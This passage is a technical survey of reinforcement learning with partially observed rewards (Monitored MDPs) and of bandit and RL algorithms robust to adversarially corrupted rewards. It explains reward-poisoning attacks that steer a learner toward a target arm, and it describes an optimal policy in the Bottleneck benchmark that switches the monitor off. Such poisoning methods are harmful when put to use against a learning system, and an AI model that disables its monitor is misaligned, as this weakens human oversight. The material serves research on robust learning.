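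The drawback is that the agent explores useless combinations as thoroughly as useful ones. With a threshold of 0.01, its target is roughly 900 tries of each combination by step 10,000.

### Rewards that are never visible

Requiring every reward to be visible somewhere is a strong requirement. For example, a supervisor who reads no Danish will never mark an answer in Danish. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) defines two reward functions as indistinguishable if the agent would see the same things under both, whatever it did. A Mon-MDP is solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent can't distinguish from the true one. Otherwise it is unsolvable, and the agent can never know whether it has found the best policy.

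Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a Mon-MDP is unsolvable if even one environment reward is never visible. The two definitions give different results when the hidden reward doesn't affect the choice. For instance, if every conversation opens with the same greeting, the assistant doesn't need to know the greeting's reward.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a problem "hopeless" only when every policy is optimal under some reward function that the agent cannot distinguish from the true one, as when the agent never sees any reward. The term is broader in partial monitoring, where a problem is hopeless if there is even one pair of competing actions that the learner cannot compare.

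Kazemipour and colleagues use an example with three actions to show what an agent should do in an unsolvable problem. RIGHT leads to a snake and UP leads to gold bars. LEFT leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After trying LEFT many times and always seeing ⊥, the agent should assume the worst about it and choose UP, the better of the other two actions.

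In general, the minimax-optimal policy is the one whose value is highest in the worst case that the agent can't rule out. Lowering a hidden reward can never raise the value of any policy, so all policies share the same worst case, in which every never-visible reward equals the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$. The agent can therefore fill in $r_{\min}$ for those rewards and plan as in an ordinary MDP. If every reward is visible somewhere, there is nothing to fill in, and the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

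The agent isn't told which rewards are never visible, however. It only knows which ones it has not seen so far.

### How Monitored MBIE-EB works

Kazemipour and colleagues adapted an algorithm for ordinary MDPs, Model-Based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus (MBIE-EB), to this situation. MBIE-EB estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities from experience, then adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to the estimated reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has done so. The agent plans with these increased rewards, which draws it towards actions it has rarely tried. The new algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, changes MBIE-EB in three ways.

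**Separate bonuses.** The agent is uncertain about the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and how both states change, so each gets its own count and bonus:

$$\tilde R = \left(\bar R^E + \frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{n_E}}\right) + \left(\bar R^M + \frac{\beta_2}{\sqrt{n_M}}\right) + \frac{\beta_3}{\sqrt{n_{EM}}}.$$

Here $\bar R^E$ and $\bar R^M$ are the average rewards seen so far, and $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ set the size of each bonus. The count $n_M$ is how often the agent has taken this monitor action in this monitor state, and $n_{EM}$ is the same count for both processes together. The environment's count, $n_E$, goes up only when the agent sees the environment reward. What the agent learns from that reward applies in every monitor state. For example, if the assistant gets a mark for a message while the supervisor is at the desk, it also knows more about how much that message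 is worth when the supervisor is away.

**Pessimism about unseen rewards.** If a reward is never visible, its count stays at zero and its bonus never shrinks, so an optimistic agent would keep returning to it forever. The algorithm therefore uses $r_{\min}$ in place of the estimate and bonus for any environment reward it has never seen. It remains optimistic about everything else.

**Episodes for observing.** Pessimism alone would make the agent give up too soon. Suppose the monitor reveals a reward only 5% of the time. The agent has a 36% chance of seeing nothing in its first 20 tries, and if it expects the worst after the first, it may never make the other 19. In some episodes the agent therefore ignores the task and collects an artificial reward for trying actions whose environment reward it has not yet seen. After n tries without success, that artificial reward is

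$$1 - e^{-b/n}$$

plus a bonus for rarely tried actions, where b sets how persistent the agent is. This is an upper estimate of the chance that the next try will reveal the reward. With b = 3, it is the highest chance at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. It falls from 0.95 after one try to 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear.

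The theoretical version runs a fixed number of these observing episodes at the start. In their experiments, Kazemipour and colleagues instead increase the number with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. They use a logarithm base of 1.005, so observing episodes still make up nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes and about 1,850 of the first 10,000.

### The guarantee and the tests

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but

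$$\tilde O\left(\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}\right)$$

steps. |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, H is the maximum episode length, and the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. ρ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the monitor reveals a reward. Rewards that are never visible don't enter into ρ, so the bound is finite even for unsolvable problems.

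If the reward least likely to be observed is visible only 5% of the time, rather than always, the bound is 20 times larger. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler bandit setting that no algorithm can essentially improve on this 1/ρ factor. This is consistent with the earlier result that randomly missing feedback multiplies bandit regret by √(1/p), because reaching the same average regret per round takes 1/p times as many rounds.

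The bound is useless for predicting actual training time. The experiments use γ = 0.99, which alone contributes a factor of ten billion, while the training curves run over thousands of steps. Kazemipour and colleagues say that the bound doesn't suggest practical settings, and they tuned the algorithm by hand for each environment.

The main test, Bottleneck, is a small grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for stopping at the treasure chest, 0.1 for stopping at the gold bars, and −10 for walking into a snake. Some cells have rewards that the agent can never see. A button switches the monitor on and off, and the agent gets −0.2 for each step while the monitor is on. The minimax-optimal policy turns the monitor off if it starts on, then takes the shortest route to the chest that avoids snakes and cells with hidden rewards.

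Monitored MBIE-EB learned this policy whether the monitor revealed rewards every time it was on or only 5% of the time, though it learned more slowly in the 5% case. Given a correct model of the monitor, it needed about 30% fewer steps in that case. Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept entering the hidden cells because no observation ever changed its random initial estimates for them. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the older method was designed for solvable problems. Kazemipour and colleagues also ran it with pessimistic initial estimates, which make it converge eventually, but it still learned more slowly than Monitored MBIE-EB, especially when the monitor had many states and actions.

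Removing parts of the algorithm confirmed what each part does. When pessimism was removed, the agent kept visiting the hidden cells. When the observing episodes were removed instead, the agent succeeded if one visit was enough to reveal a reward, but failed if each visit had only a 5% chance of revealing it.

On 48 benchmarks from the earlier paper, Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than Directed Exploration-Exploitation on 43 and about as well on the other five. The monitors included ones that hide rewards at random, ones the agent must ask, and one it can use only after a correct sequence of actions. But every reward in these benchmarks is visible somewhere, so they don't test what happens when a reward is never visible. Some of the lead may also have little to do with hidden rewards, since Monitored MBIE-EB won clearly on River Swim, a standard exploration problem, even with all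 rewards visible. All the scores come from separate test episodes without exploration, so they leave out whatever the agent lost while it was observing.

### The cost of pessimism

In Bottleneck, the true reward in every hidden cell is −10, the lowest in the environment, so pessimism about hidden rewards is correct and does not reduce the reward the agent earns. When a hidden action is good, pessimism reduces that reward by steering the agent away from the action.

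If the LEFT, UP and RIGHT example has the same rewards, LEFT is worth either 1 or −10 and UP is worth 0.1. When LEFT leads to the chest, the minimax agent earns 0.9 less than it could in every episode and never learns this. An agent that maximised its expected reward would choose LEFT if it were more than about 92% sure of the chest. The minimax agent chooses UP even at 99.9%, because it considers which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

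The agent can lose much more than the hidden action's reward. If the only route to a visible chest crosses one hidden cell, the agent counts the crossing as −10 and settles for the gold. A minimax assistant whose supervisor can't read Danish would avoid Danish customers altogether if it could, even if it answered them well.

No algorithm can avoid this loss by learning more from the same monitor. An agent that takes LEFT because it might lead to the chest will also take LEFT in an otherwise identical problem where it leads to a snake, since it can't tell the two problems apart. To do better, the agent needs a monitor that reveals more of the rewards, or some reason to think hidden rewards resemble visible ones.

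### Guessing hidden rewards from similar ones

Monitored MBIE-EB learns about each state separately, so seeing the reward for watering one plant doesn't help it predict the reward for watering another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead trained a neural network on the visible rewards and used its predictions in place of all environment rewards, seen or unseen. They tested this on a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid, a task with more than 10¹⁸ possible states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor.

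In the first test, the robot could turn on monitoring at any step to see its reward, for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward network, it soon learned to water well and stopped monitoring. A second robot, which counted ⊥ as 0, kept monitoring all the time because watering a dry plant seemed to earn 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. A third robot, which discarded every step with a hidden reward, learned to monitor whenever it watered.

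The second test revealed rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot observes can rule out that watering is bad on the right. A minimax-optimal robot would count every step on the right as −1, even standing still, so it would stay on the left and let half the plants dry out. The robot with the reward network watered both halves almost equally well, because it treated plants on the right like plants on the left, and the two were in fact alike.

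Then Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the right half, where watering one reduces the reward by 1. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different in its input, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call overgeneralization. A minimax robot would have avoided watering the cacti, but only because it wouldn't have watered anything on the right.

A compromise was to train 500 reward networks on the same data from different random starting points. The most cautious policy draws ten networks at a time and learns from whichever gives it the lowest score. The cacti were now in both halves, so that the robot could learn about them, and new kinds of plant appeared only on the right. With a single reward network, the robot watered one of these new kinds about four times an episode, though this varied a lot between runs (95% interval 0.8 to 8). The cautious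 policy cut this to about a fifth of that, while watering familiar plants on the right 16% more often. Almost all of the improvement came from that one new kind, because the robot trained with a single network hardly ever watered the others.

This caution works only where the networks disagree. If all ten make the same error about cacti, the lowest score is wrong too. This caution also has a milder form of the minimax policy's drawback, because the robot waters unfamiliar plants less whether or not they need water.

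A peer-reviewed version with the same title (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) adds a formal definition of overgeneralization but still assumes that every visible reward is true. That assumption matters more for a network than for a table, because a network trained on a false reward in the left half would spread the error to similar plants on the right.

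## Bandit algorithms under a limited amount of corruption

The methods so far rely on every mark that arrives being true. Once some marks may be false, the assistant cannot tell which ones to discard, and any guarantee needs a limit on how much falsification there is. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the standard model for bandits. Each round has four steps:

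1. The learner chooses a probability for each of the K arms.
2. Each arm's fixed distribution produces a true reward between 0 and 1.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the probabilities and everything from earlier rounds, and may change the rewards.
4. The learner draws an arm and sees that arm's reward, true or false.

If $r_t(a)$ is the true reward of arm a in round t and $\tilde r_t(a)$ is the changed one, the adversary must keep

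$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \left|\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)\right| \le C.$$

Only the largest change in each round counts toward the budget, so turning one style's 1 into a 0 uses one unit, and so does doing it to ten styles at once. The adversary is weak because it chooses its changes before the learner draws an arm.

The model suits problems where most feedback is uncorrupted. In click fraud, for example, a bot searches for terms that bring up a competitor's advertisement but never clicks on it, so the advertisement looks unpopular. Corruption can also be unintentional, as when building work next door lowers a restaurant's ratings for a month.

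### Why a standard algorithm fails

Most bandit algorithms for honest rewards use some form of upper confidence bound (UCB). The assistant scores each style by its average mark so far plus a bonus that shrinks as it uses the style more, then picks the style with the highest score. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study a version whose bonus, for marks between 0 and 1, is

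$$1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}},$$

where n is the number of times the assistant has used the style by round t.

Suppose the two styles have true averages of 0.8 and 0.7, and the assistant chooses between them for a million rounds. With uncorrupted marks, it uses the weaker style about 2,800 times, and its regret is about 280. If an attacker turns every mark for the better style into a 0, that style's score is only its bonus, which falls below 0.7 after about 63 uses. The assistant then uses the weaker style almost every time, and its regret on true marks is about 100,000.

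The attacker has removed 63 marks averaging 0.8, a total corruption of about 50. That is 0.005% of the largest possible change over a million rounds. In a run ten times as long, the attacker would need a total corruption of only about 60, because the bonus grows with the logarithm of t, so the assistant very rarely returns to the better style.

A weak adversary can do this too. UCB makes no random choices, so the adversary can work out which style comes next and corrupt its mark in advance.

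Active arm elimination is a similar algorithm with an even worse failure. It uses all remaining styles in turn and permanently drops any style whose average is clearly below another's. If false marks lead it to drop the best style early, it never uses that style again and so cannot correct the mistake.

### What an attack needs to know

In the example, the attacker wrote 0 every time. Jun and colleagues ask how little an attacker can change the rewards and still make the learner choose a target arm in almost every round. Their attacker intercepts each reward before it reaches the learner, as someone with access to the system that matches clicks with advertisements could. This is a strong adversary because it sees both the learner's chosen arm and the true reward before deciding how much to subtract.

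An attacker needs far less total corruption to lower the other arms' rewards than to raise the target arm's, because the learner chooses the other arms only about log T times. A successful attack makes the learner choose the target in nearly all T rounds, so an attacker who had to inflate the reward each time would need total corruption proportional to T.

If the attacker knew all the true averages, it could subtract just enough from each better arm's rewards to bring that arm's average below the target's. An attacker without that knowledge could subtract some constant A from every other arm's reward, but this works only if A is larger than the biggest true gap between another arm's average and the target's. In the attack by Jun and colleagues, the attacker estimates the averages as it goes. Whenever the learner uses another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's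 observed average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin shrinks as the attacker sees more true rewards.

This attack provably works against UCB and against ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually picks the arm that looks best but sometimes picks one at random. In both cases, the total change to the rewards grows only like log T. An attacker who knows the length of the run can reduce this to √(log T) against UCB by making an arm's first few rewards so low that the learner hardly ever returns to it. That requires rewards with no fixed minimum, so it isn't possible with marks between 0 and 1.

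*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives another attack on UCB and the first lower bound on the total corruption such an attack needs. The attack's total corruption matches this bound up to a factor of log log T. The paper suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms such as ε-greedy, but its attack works only on UCB.

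### Layers that meet less corruption

If the assistant knows C, the simplest defence is to be less certain. A total corruption of C can move the average of n marks by at most C/n, so the assistant can add C/n to the margin of error it already uses for chance. Lykouris and colleagues show that active arm elimination with these wider margins almost never drops the best style. With two styles, its regret is of order

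$$C + \frac{\log T}{\Delta},$$

where Δ is the gap between their true averages.

However, this caution increases the assistant's regret even if nobody attacks. With C = 1,000 and a gap of 0.1, the assistant must use each style at least 20,000 times before the margins are small enough to drop the weaker one. Using the weaker style that many times adds 2,000 to its regret.

Lykouris and colleagues' main algorithm needs no value for C and learns faster when the marks are honest. It runs about log₂ T copies of active arm elimination, called layers, each with its own record of marks. In every round it draws one layer at random, choosing layer k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and only that layer picks a style and learns from the mark. The adversary has to commit its corruption before the draw, so on average layer k meets only C/2ᵏ of it. For C = 1,000:

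| Layer | Share of rounds | Average corruption it meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 62.5 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 |

Layer 1 learns quickly but is easily misled by corrupted marks, while layer 10 learns slowly from marks that are almost free of corruption. With 99% probability, layer 10 receives less than 8 units of corruption in total, and even 8 units spread over 1,000 marks would move their average by only 0.008. When any layer drops a style, all faster layers must drop it too, so the algorithm doesn't need to know that layer 10 is the one to trust. A misled fast layer uses the wrong style only until a slower layer rules it out. If a fast layer has no styles left, the assistant uses one that the next slower layers still allow.

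A strong adversary, which sees the chosen style, could get around this. Once the fast layers have dropped the best style, only slower layers still use it, so the adversary can save its budget for the rounds when they choose it.

Even against a weak adversary, the correction may come late. If layer 10 needs 2,000 of its own rounds to separate the two styles, it takes about two million rounds to get them. The fast layers may use the weaker style for most of that time and lose about 200,000. In general, corruption multiplies the usual regret instead of adding to it. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

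$$KC \sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_a},$$

plus the usual regret for honest marks. Here $a^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_a$ is how far arm a's true average falls below that of $a^*$. Lykouris and colleagues count observed rewards, but they note that the same guarantee holds for true rewards, since the two totals differ by at most C.

### Letting bad arms recover

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaces the multiplication with an addition. Its algorithm is called BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse", because it never permanently drops an arm. The algorithm divides the run into epochs, most of them about four times as long as the one before. In each epoch it uses an arm roughly in proportion to $1/\hat\Delta^2$, where $\hat\Delta$ is its estimate of the arm's gap. This estimate has a minimum value that halves every epoch.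 In a two-arm problem, an arm with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets about 9% of the rounds in the sixth epoch and about 0.01% in the eleventh.

BARBAR estimates the gaps using only the previous epoch's rewards, so an early attack loses its effect. Because the arms are drawn at random, a weak adversary can't target the few rounds in which a rarely chosen arm is drawn. A total corruption of 1,000 in an epoch of 100,000 rounds can shift an arm's average by at most about 0.02. To hide a gap of 0.1, the adversary needs corruption comparable to 0.1 per round, and with two arms the longer epoch that follows then adds regret that is only a small multiple of the total corruption used.

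The regret on true rewards is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

$$KC + \sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_a}.$$

The factor K comes from attacks that make all arms look equal. Suppose that, without corruption, one arm always earns 1 and nine others always earn 0, and the adversary makes the good arm earn 0 for a whole epoch. BARBAR no longer uses data from earlier epochs, so in the next epoch it plays all ten arms about equally, and the loss is on the order of 9C. Gupta and colleagues use this example to show that their analysis of BARBAR is essentially tight.

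BARBAR's constants are also large. With two arms and a million rounds, the first epoch takes over 20,000 rounds, during which the algorithm chooses between the arms at random.

### One algorithm for honest and adversarial rewards

Zimmert and Seldin (2018) instead started from algorithms for bandits in which an adversary may choose every reward. These algorithms already cope with misleading rewards, but their regret is usually of order √(KT) even when rewards are uncorrupted and log T is possible. Their algorithm, *Tsallis-INF*, achieves regret of order log T in that case and √(KT) against an adversary, without advance knowledge of which case applies.

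Like exponential weights, Tsallis-INF keeps an importance-weighted estimate $\hat L_i$ of each arm's total loss. The difference lies in how it turns the totals into probabilities:

$$w_i = \frac{4}{\left(\eta_t\,(\hat L_i - x)\right)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt t},$$

where x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a style's true average is worse by Δ, its total loss is behind by about Δt after t rounds, and its probability is about 1/(Δ²t). With a gap of 0.1, this is about 1% after 10,000 rounds and 0.01% after a million. Summed over the run, the assistant uses the weaker style about (log T)/Δ² times and loses Δ each time, so its regret is about (log T)/Δ. Less exploration would make it too likely to settle on the wrong style.

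The same algorithm withstands corruption for two reasons. Whatever the marks are, its observed regret is small if it rarely uses the weaker styles. And corruption can make observed regret lower than true regret by at most 2C, so the assistant can't use weaker styles often without the loss showing up in its observed regret. Zimmert and Seldin combine these facts to bound the observed regret by the order of

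$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_a} + \sqrt{C \sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}}.$$

It also never exceeds 4√(KT) + 1, even if the adversary chooses all the rewards. Adding 2C to the first bound gives a bound on regret on true rewards. The square root is then no larger in order than the other terms, so the bound is of order C + Σ(log T)/Δ, without BARBAR's factor K. This bound applies to the average over runs, whereas BARBAR's holds with high probability in a single run.

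The proof assumes a single best arm, though Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest this isn't necessary. In their simulations with uncorrupted rewards and average losses near 0.5, Tsallis-INF did slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB. In another simulation, the arms' average losses rose and fell together, so the gaps between them stayed fixed. Thompson sampling and UCB then lost almost as much as a learner that never improves, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

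*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) tightened the bound without changing the algorithm. In the term that contains C, it replaces log T with a logarithm that shrinks as C grows, so the bound stays useful even when C is almost proportional to T.

For two styles with a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the bounds come out roughly as follows, leaving out constant factors:

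| Algorithm | Which rewards the regret counts | Must know C? | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with wider margins | True | Yes | 1,100 |
| Layered elimination | Observed or true | No | 290,000 |
| BARBAR | True | No | 4,100 |
| Tsallis-INF | Observed | No | 500 |
| Tsallis-INF, with 2C added | True | No | 2,500 |

An assistant that always used the weaker style would lose 100,000, so the layered bound is vacuous here. The other rows can be used to compare orders of magnitude but not to predict performance, because the missing constants can be large.

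### Why some loss is unavoidable

When regret is measured on true rewards, no algorithm can do better than order C. Lykouris and colleagues give an example in which one style always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. The adversary makes the two look identical for the first C rounds, so the assistant can only guess. It is wrong half the time and loses C/2, or 500 when C = 1,000. Knowing C in advance doesn't help, because the marks in those rounds don't show which style is better.

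If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of the rounds, the unavoidable loss grows in proportion to T, but the loss per round can still be small. For example, if one round in a hundred is corrupted, an algorithm with an additive bound of order C loses on the order of 0.01 per round.

This is consistent with Tsallis-INF's limit of 4√(KT) + 1, which doesn't depend on C, because that limit applies only to observed regret. With two styles, observed regret stays below 5,700 over a million rounds even if an attacker falsifies every mark. Gupta and colleagues explain that such an algorithm makes up for its losses on honest rounds with false rewards on corrupted ones. They argue that observed regret is the wrong measure for click fraud or fake reviews, where nobody wants the false rewards.

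Lykouris and colleagues prove a separate lower bound for observed rewards. If an algorithm's regret grows only like log T on uncorrupted rewards, then for some budgets C an adversary can, with constant probability, cause a loss of order C. Such an algorithm tries a bad-looking arm so rarely that the run contains a long stretch with only a handful of trials of that arm. The adversary makes the best arm look bad until that stretch begins and then stops, and the algorithm takes a long time to detect the change. The smaller bound for Tsallis-INF is consistent with this result because it bounds an average, in which runs with negative regret can offset runs with large losses.

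A strong adversary can do more damage with the same budget. Suppose one of ten styles earns 1 and the others earn 0, and the adversary gives the good style a 0 whenever the assistant uses it. All ten then look alike, so the assistant has no reason to use the good one more than about once in ten rounds. A budget of 1,000 therefore lasts about 10,000 rounds, and the assistant loses about 9,000 in reward. A weak adversary facing random choices would have to use one unit every round and run out after 1,000 rounds. The factor K is therefore unavoidable against a strong adversary when the arms have nothing in common.

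### When actions share features

Actions often have features in common. In a linear bandit, each action is described by a list of d numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. An answering style, for example, might have numbers for length, formality and how many examples it includes. The assistant can then predict the mark for a style it has never tried, and its regret depends more on d than on the number of styles. But a false mark for one style also distorts the predictions for others.

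The standard algorithm, OFUL, estimates the weights by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty, much like UCB. The uncertainty u of a style is high if the assistant has seen few styles with similar features. False marks for such styles do the most damage because there is little other evidence to correct them. He and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore give less weight to marks for uncertain styles. A mark counts fully if u is below some threshold α. Above it, the weight is

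$$\frac{\alpha}{u}.$$

Corrupting a mark by c can move the estimate by at most about c times u times the weight, which is never more than αc, so all the corruption together can move it by at most αC. With α at about √d/C, this limit is about √d, roughly the size of the error from ordinary noise. For five features and C = 1,000, the threshold α is about 0.002, so a mark for a style with an uncertainty of 0.2 gets a weight of about 1%.

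Without the weights, the analysis has a term of order C√T, which for C = 1,000 is already as large as a run of a million rounds. With them, the regret on true rewards is of order

$$d\sqrt T + dC,$$

up to logarithmic factors, even against a strong adversary. For five features and a million rounds, both terms are 5,000. Di and Gu cite a matching lower bound, so only the logarithmic factors could still improve.

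This kind of robustness can increase an algorithm's regret when there is no corruption. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) tested an earlier robust algorithm that sorts observations into several levels, averaging the results over ten simulated runs. Without corruption, the algorithm had higher regret than OFUL, which is not robust. Once the amount of corruption, C, reached 180, it had much lower regret than the non-robust algorithms.

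These results assume that the true weights stay fixed. In October 2026, Di and Gu extended the result to the case where an adversary chooses new weights each round and a strong adversary also falsifies the marks. The usual method of dividing by an action's probability is unsafe against a strong adversary, and the best earlier method of avoiding large multipliers had a regret of order √(d³T) + dC. With 100 features and a million rounds, the first term alone is a million, so the bound is vacuous.

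Di and Gu's algorithm, CRW-FTRL, gives each action a radius that can grow but never shrink. This radius, instead of the action's probability, determines how far a false mark can move the estimates. The algorithm also adjusts its choice of probabilities to offset the remaining error. For K actions, the regret on true rewards is of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC,$$

again up to logarithmic factors. For a general set of actions it is d√T + dC, the same order as with fixed weights, and the first term in the example falls from a million to 100,000. The general version isn't practical, however. It replaces the action set with a fine grid whose size grows exponentially with d, and Di and Gu leave an efficient algorithm as an open problem.

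### What knowing C in advance buys

How much the learner gains from knowing C depends on the problem. For ordinary bandits with a weak adversary, Gupta and colleagues show that knowing C reduces the corruption term from KC to C. With K = 10 arms and C = 1,000, the term falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The learner makes every epoch last at least on the order of C rounds, mostly by repeating the arm that is currently ahead, so the averages stay accurate even if the whole attack falls within one epoch. Knowing the smallest gap or the best arm's true average gives the same reduction. For average regret with a single best arm, though, Tsallis-INF achieves a term of order C without any of this information.

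Uncertainty weighting and CRW-FTRL need a value for the corruption budget C. The learner can use a guess, because a bound that holds for one budget also holds for any smaller attack. In a linear bandit, guessing √T keeps the regret at order d√T for every attack up to that size, which is 1,000 in a run of a million rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover larger attacks. A much higher guess weakens the guarantee, because the bound then grows with the guess even if the true corruption is zero.

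The gap is widest when the assistant must also respect a limit that it has to learn about, such as a maximum average rate of complaints. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where C measures corruption in the feedback about such limits, while the losses may change arbitrarily. If the learner knows C, its regret and the amount by which it breaks the limits are both of order √T + C. If it doesn't know C and sees only the complaints about the style it used, the paper's algorithm still breaks the limits by only √T + C, but its regret bound rises to √T + C√T. With C = 10 and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 11,000 instead of 1,010. The increase disappears if the learner sees, after each round, how every style would have done against the limits.

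## Corrupted rewards in sequential environments

In a bandit problem, a false mark distorts the estimate for one answering style, or for similar ones. In an MDP, a state's estimated value includes the rewards expected afterwards, so the error spreads to every state that leads to the false mark. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an attacker changes the last mark of a scripted conversation from 0 to 1. If the assistant learns from that mark as if it were correct, it overestimates the value of the last message by 1, the message before it by 0.9, and the message five steps before the last by 0.59. If the attacker adds 1 to every mark in a very long conversation, the overestimate for the first message approaches 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

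False marks also change what the assistant learns next. A bandit learner can return to any arm in the next round, but an MDP learner may need several correct steps to reach the state where it could discover its mistake. If the assistant can answer well only after asking a clarifying question, an attacker can stop it from asking by lowering only the marks for the question. The assistant then never gives the good answer, so accurate marks for that answer don't help.

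### From multiplying the loss to adding to it

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee for this problem. It studies tasks that restart after H steps, such as conversations of H messages. Before each episode, the learner commits to a policy, which may be random. The adversary sees the policy and may then replace the rewards and transitions for that episode. C is the number of episodes the adversary corrupts.

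The bandit methods don't carry over directly. Corrupted rewards mislead optimistic algorithms as easily as they mislead UCB. Elimination, which picks at random among the actions it hasn't ruled out, explores too slowly. If a reward arrives only after the right choice between two actions at each of 20 steps, choosing at random earns it about once in a million episodes. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the regret of simple elimination can grow exponentially with the episode length H.

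Their algorithm keeps the layers of the bandit version, but each layer acts optimistically among the actions that remain plausible under the slower layers' estimates. In a sequential environment, a slow layer's policy may lead to different states, leaving it without data on the states where a fast layer is making mistakes. The algorithm therefore lets a slower layer take over in the middle of an episode. If a fast layer steers a conversation into an unusual state, a slower one sometimes finishes the conversation and collects data on that state's value. With the published probabilities, the fastest layer still finishes roughly four conversations in five.

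The resulting regret bound contains C√T, so corruption multiplies the usual regret, and it also contains C². Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the multiplication but kept the square, and their algorithm needs too much computation to be practical. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reached √T + C with an efficient algorithm that doesn't need to know C. For a million episodes, each worth at most 1, the bounds come out as follows, leaving out all factors except C and T:

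| Result | Bound | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | More than a million |
| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 11,000 | More than a million |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,100 | 11,000 |

An earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the order √T + C. As in the bandit case, the adversary can make the early episodes uninformative, and it has H chances to cause a loss in an episode with H separate choices.

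### How to manage without knowing C

Algorithms that know the amount of corruption, C, could already achieve a bound of order √T + C. Wei and colleagues run several copies of such an algorithm, each with a different guess at C. For a million episodes, the guesses start at about √T = 1,000, because guarding against that much corruption doesn't change the order of the bound. They double from there to 2,000, 4,000 and so on. In each episode, the method draws one copy at random, with probabilities of about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and only that copy acts and learns.

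As with the bandit layers, each copy encounters only its share of the corruption. The copy that assumes a corruption level of 4,000 runs in about an eighth of the episodes, so it has to withstand only about 500. The copies that assume 1,000 and 2,000 also have to withstand only about 500 each. Protecting against this corruption lowers the reward of each copy by about the same amount.

The method then compares the copies' average observed rewards. If every guess is high enough, the averages stay close together. If a copy with a lower guess falls behind one with a higher guess by more than chance and its own guarantee allow, the lowest guess must be too low. The method drops the copy with that guess and restarts the others. If C is really 3,000, the method will almost certainly never drop a copy whose guess is at least 3,000. It may also keep the copies for 1,000 and 2,000, but only if they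 keep up with the rest, in which case their wrong guesses do little harm.

If one policy is better than all others by Δ, a more elaborate version replaces √T with 1/Δ whenever 1/Δ is smaller. It picks as its candidate the policy that the copy with the lowest guess uses most often, then keeps testing that candidate against the alternatives.

These results are for small environments where the learner can keep a separate record for every state. When states share features, as styles did in the linear bandit, Wei and colleagues' computationally efficient algorithm has a bound of order √((1 + C)T). For C = 100 and a million episodes, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,100 for √T + C. They also reach √T + C, but only with an algorithm that isn't computationally efficient. Ye, He and colleagues (2024) get the same √T + C order in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial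 Corruption* for a learner that estimates the transition probabilities, by adapting uncertainty weighting to that task.

### False rewards and altered transitions

A corrupted transition is a real change in what happens, which the learner observes accurately. For example, if an attacker makes customers hang up after a clarifying question, the assistant sees them hang up. The harm comes from learning that questions end conversations when they normally don't. Wei and colleagues therefore measure regret by how well the learner's policies would do under the normal rewards and transitions.

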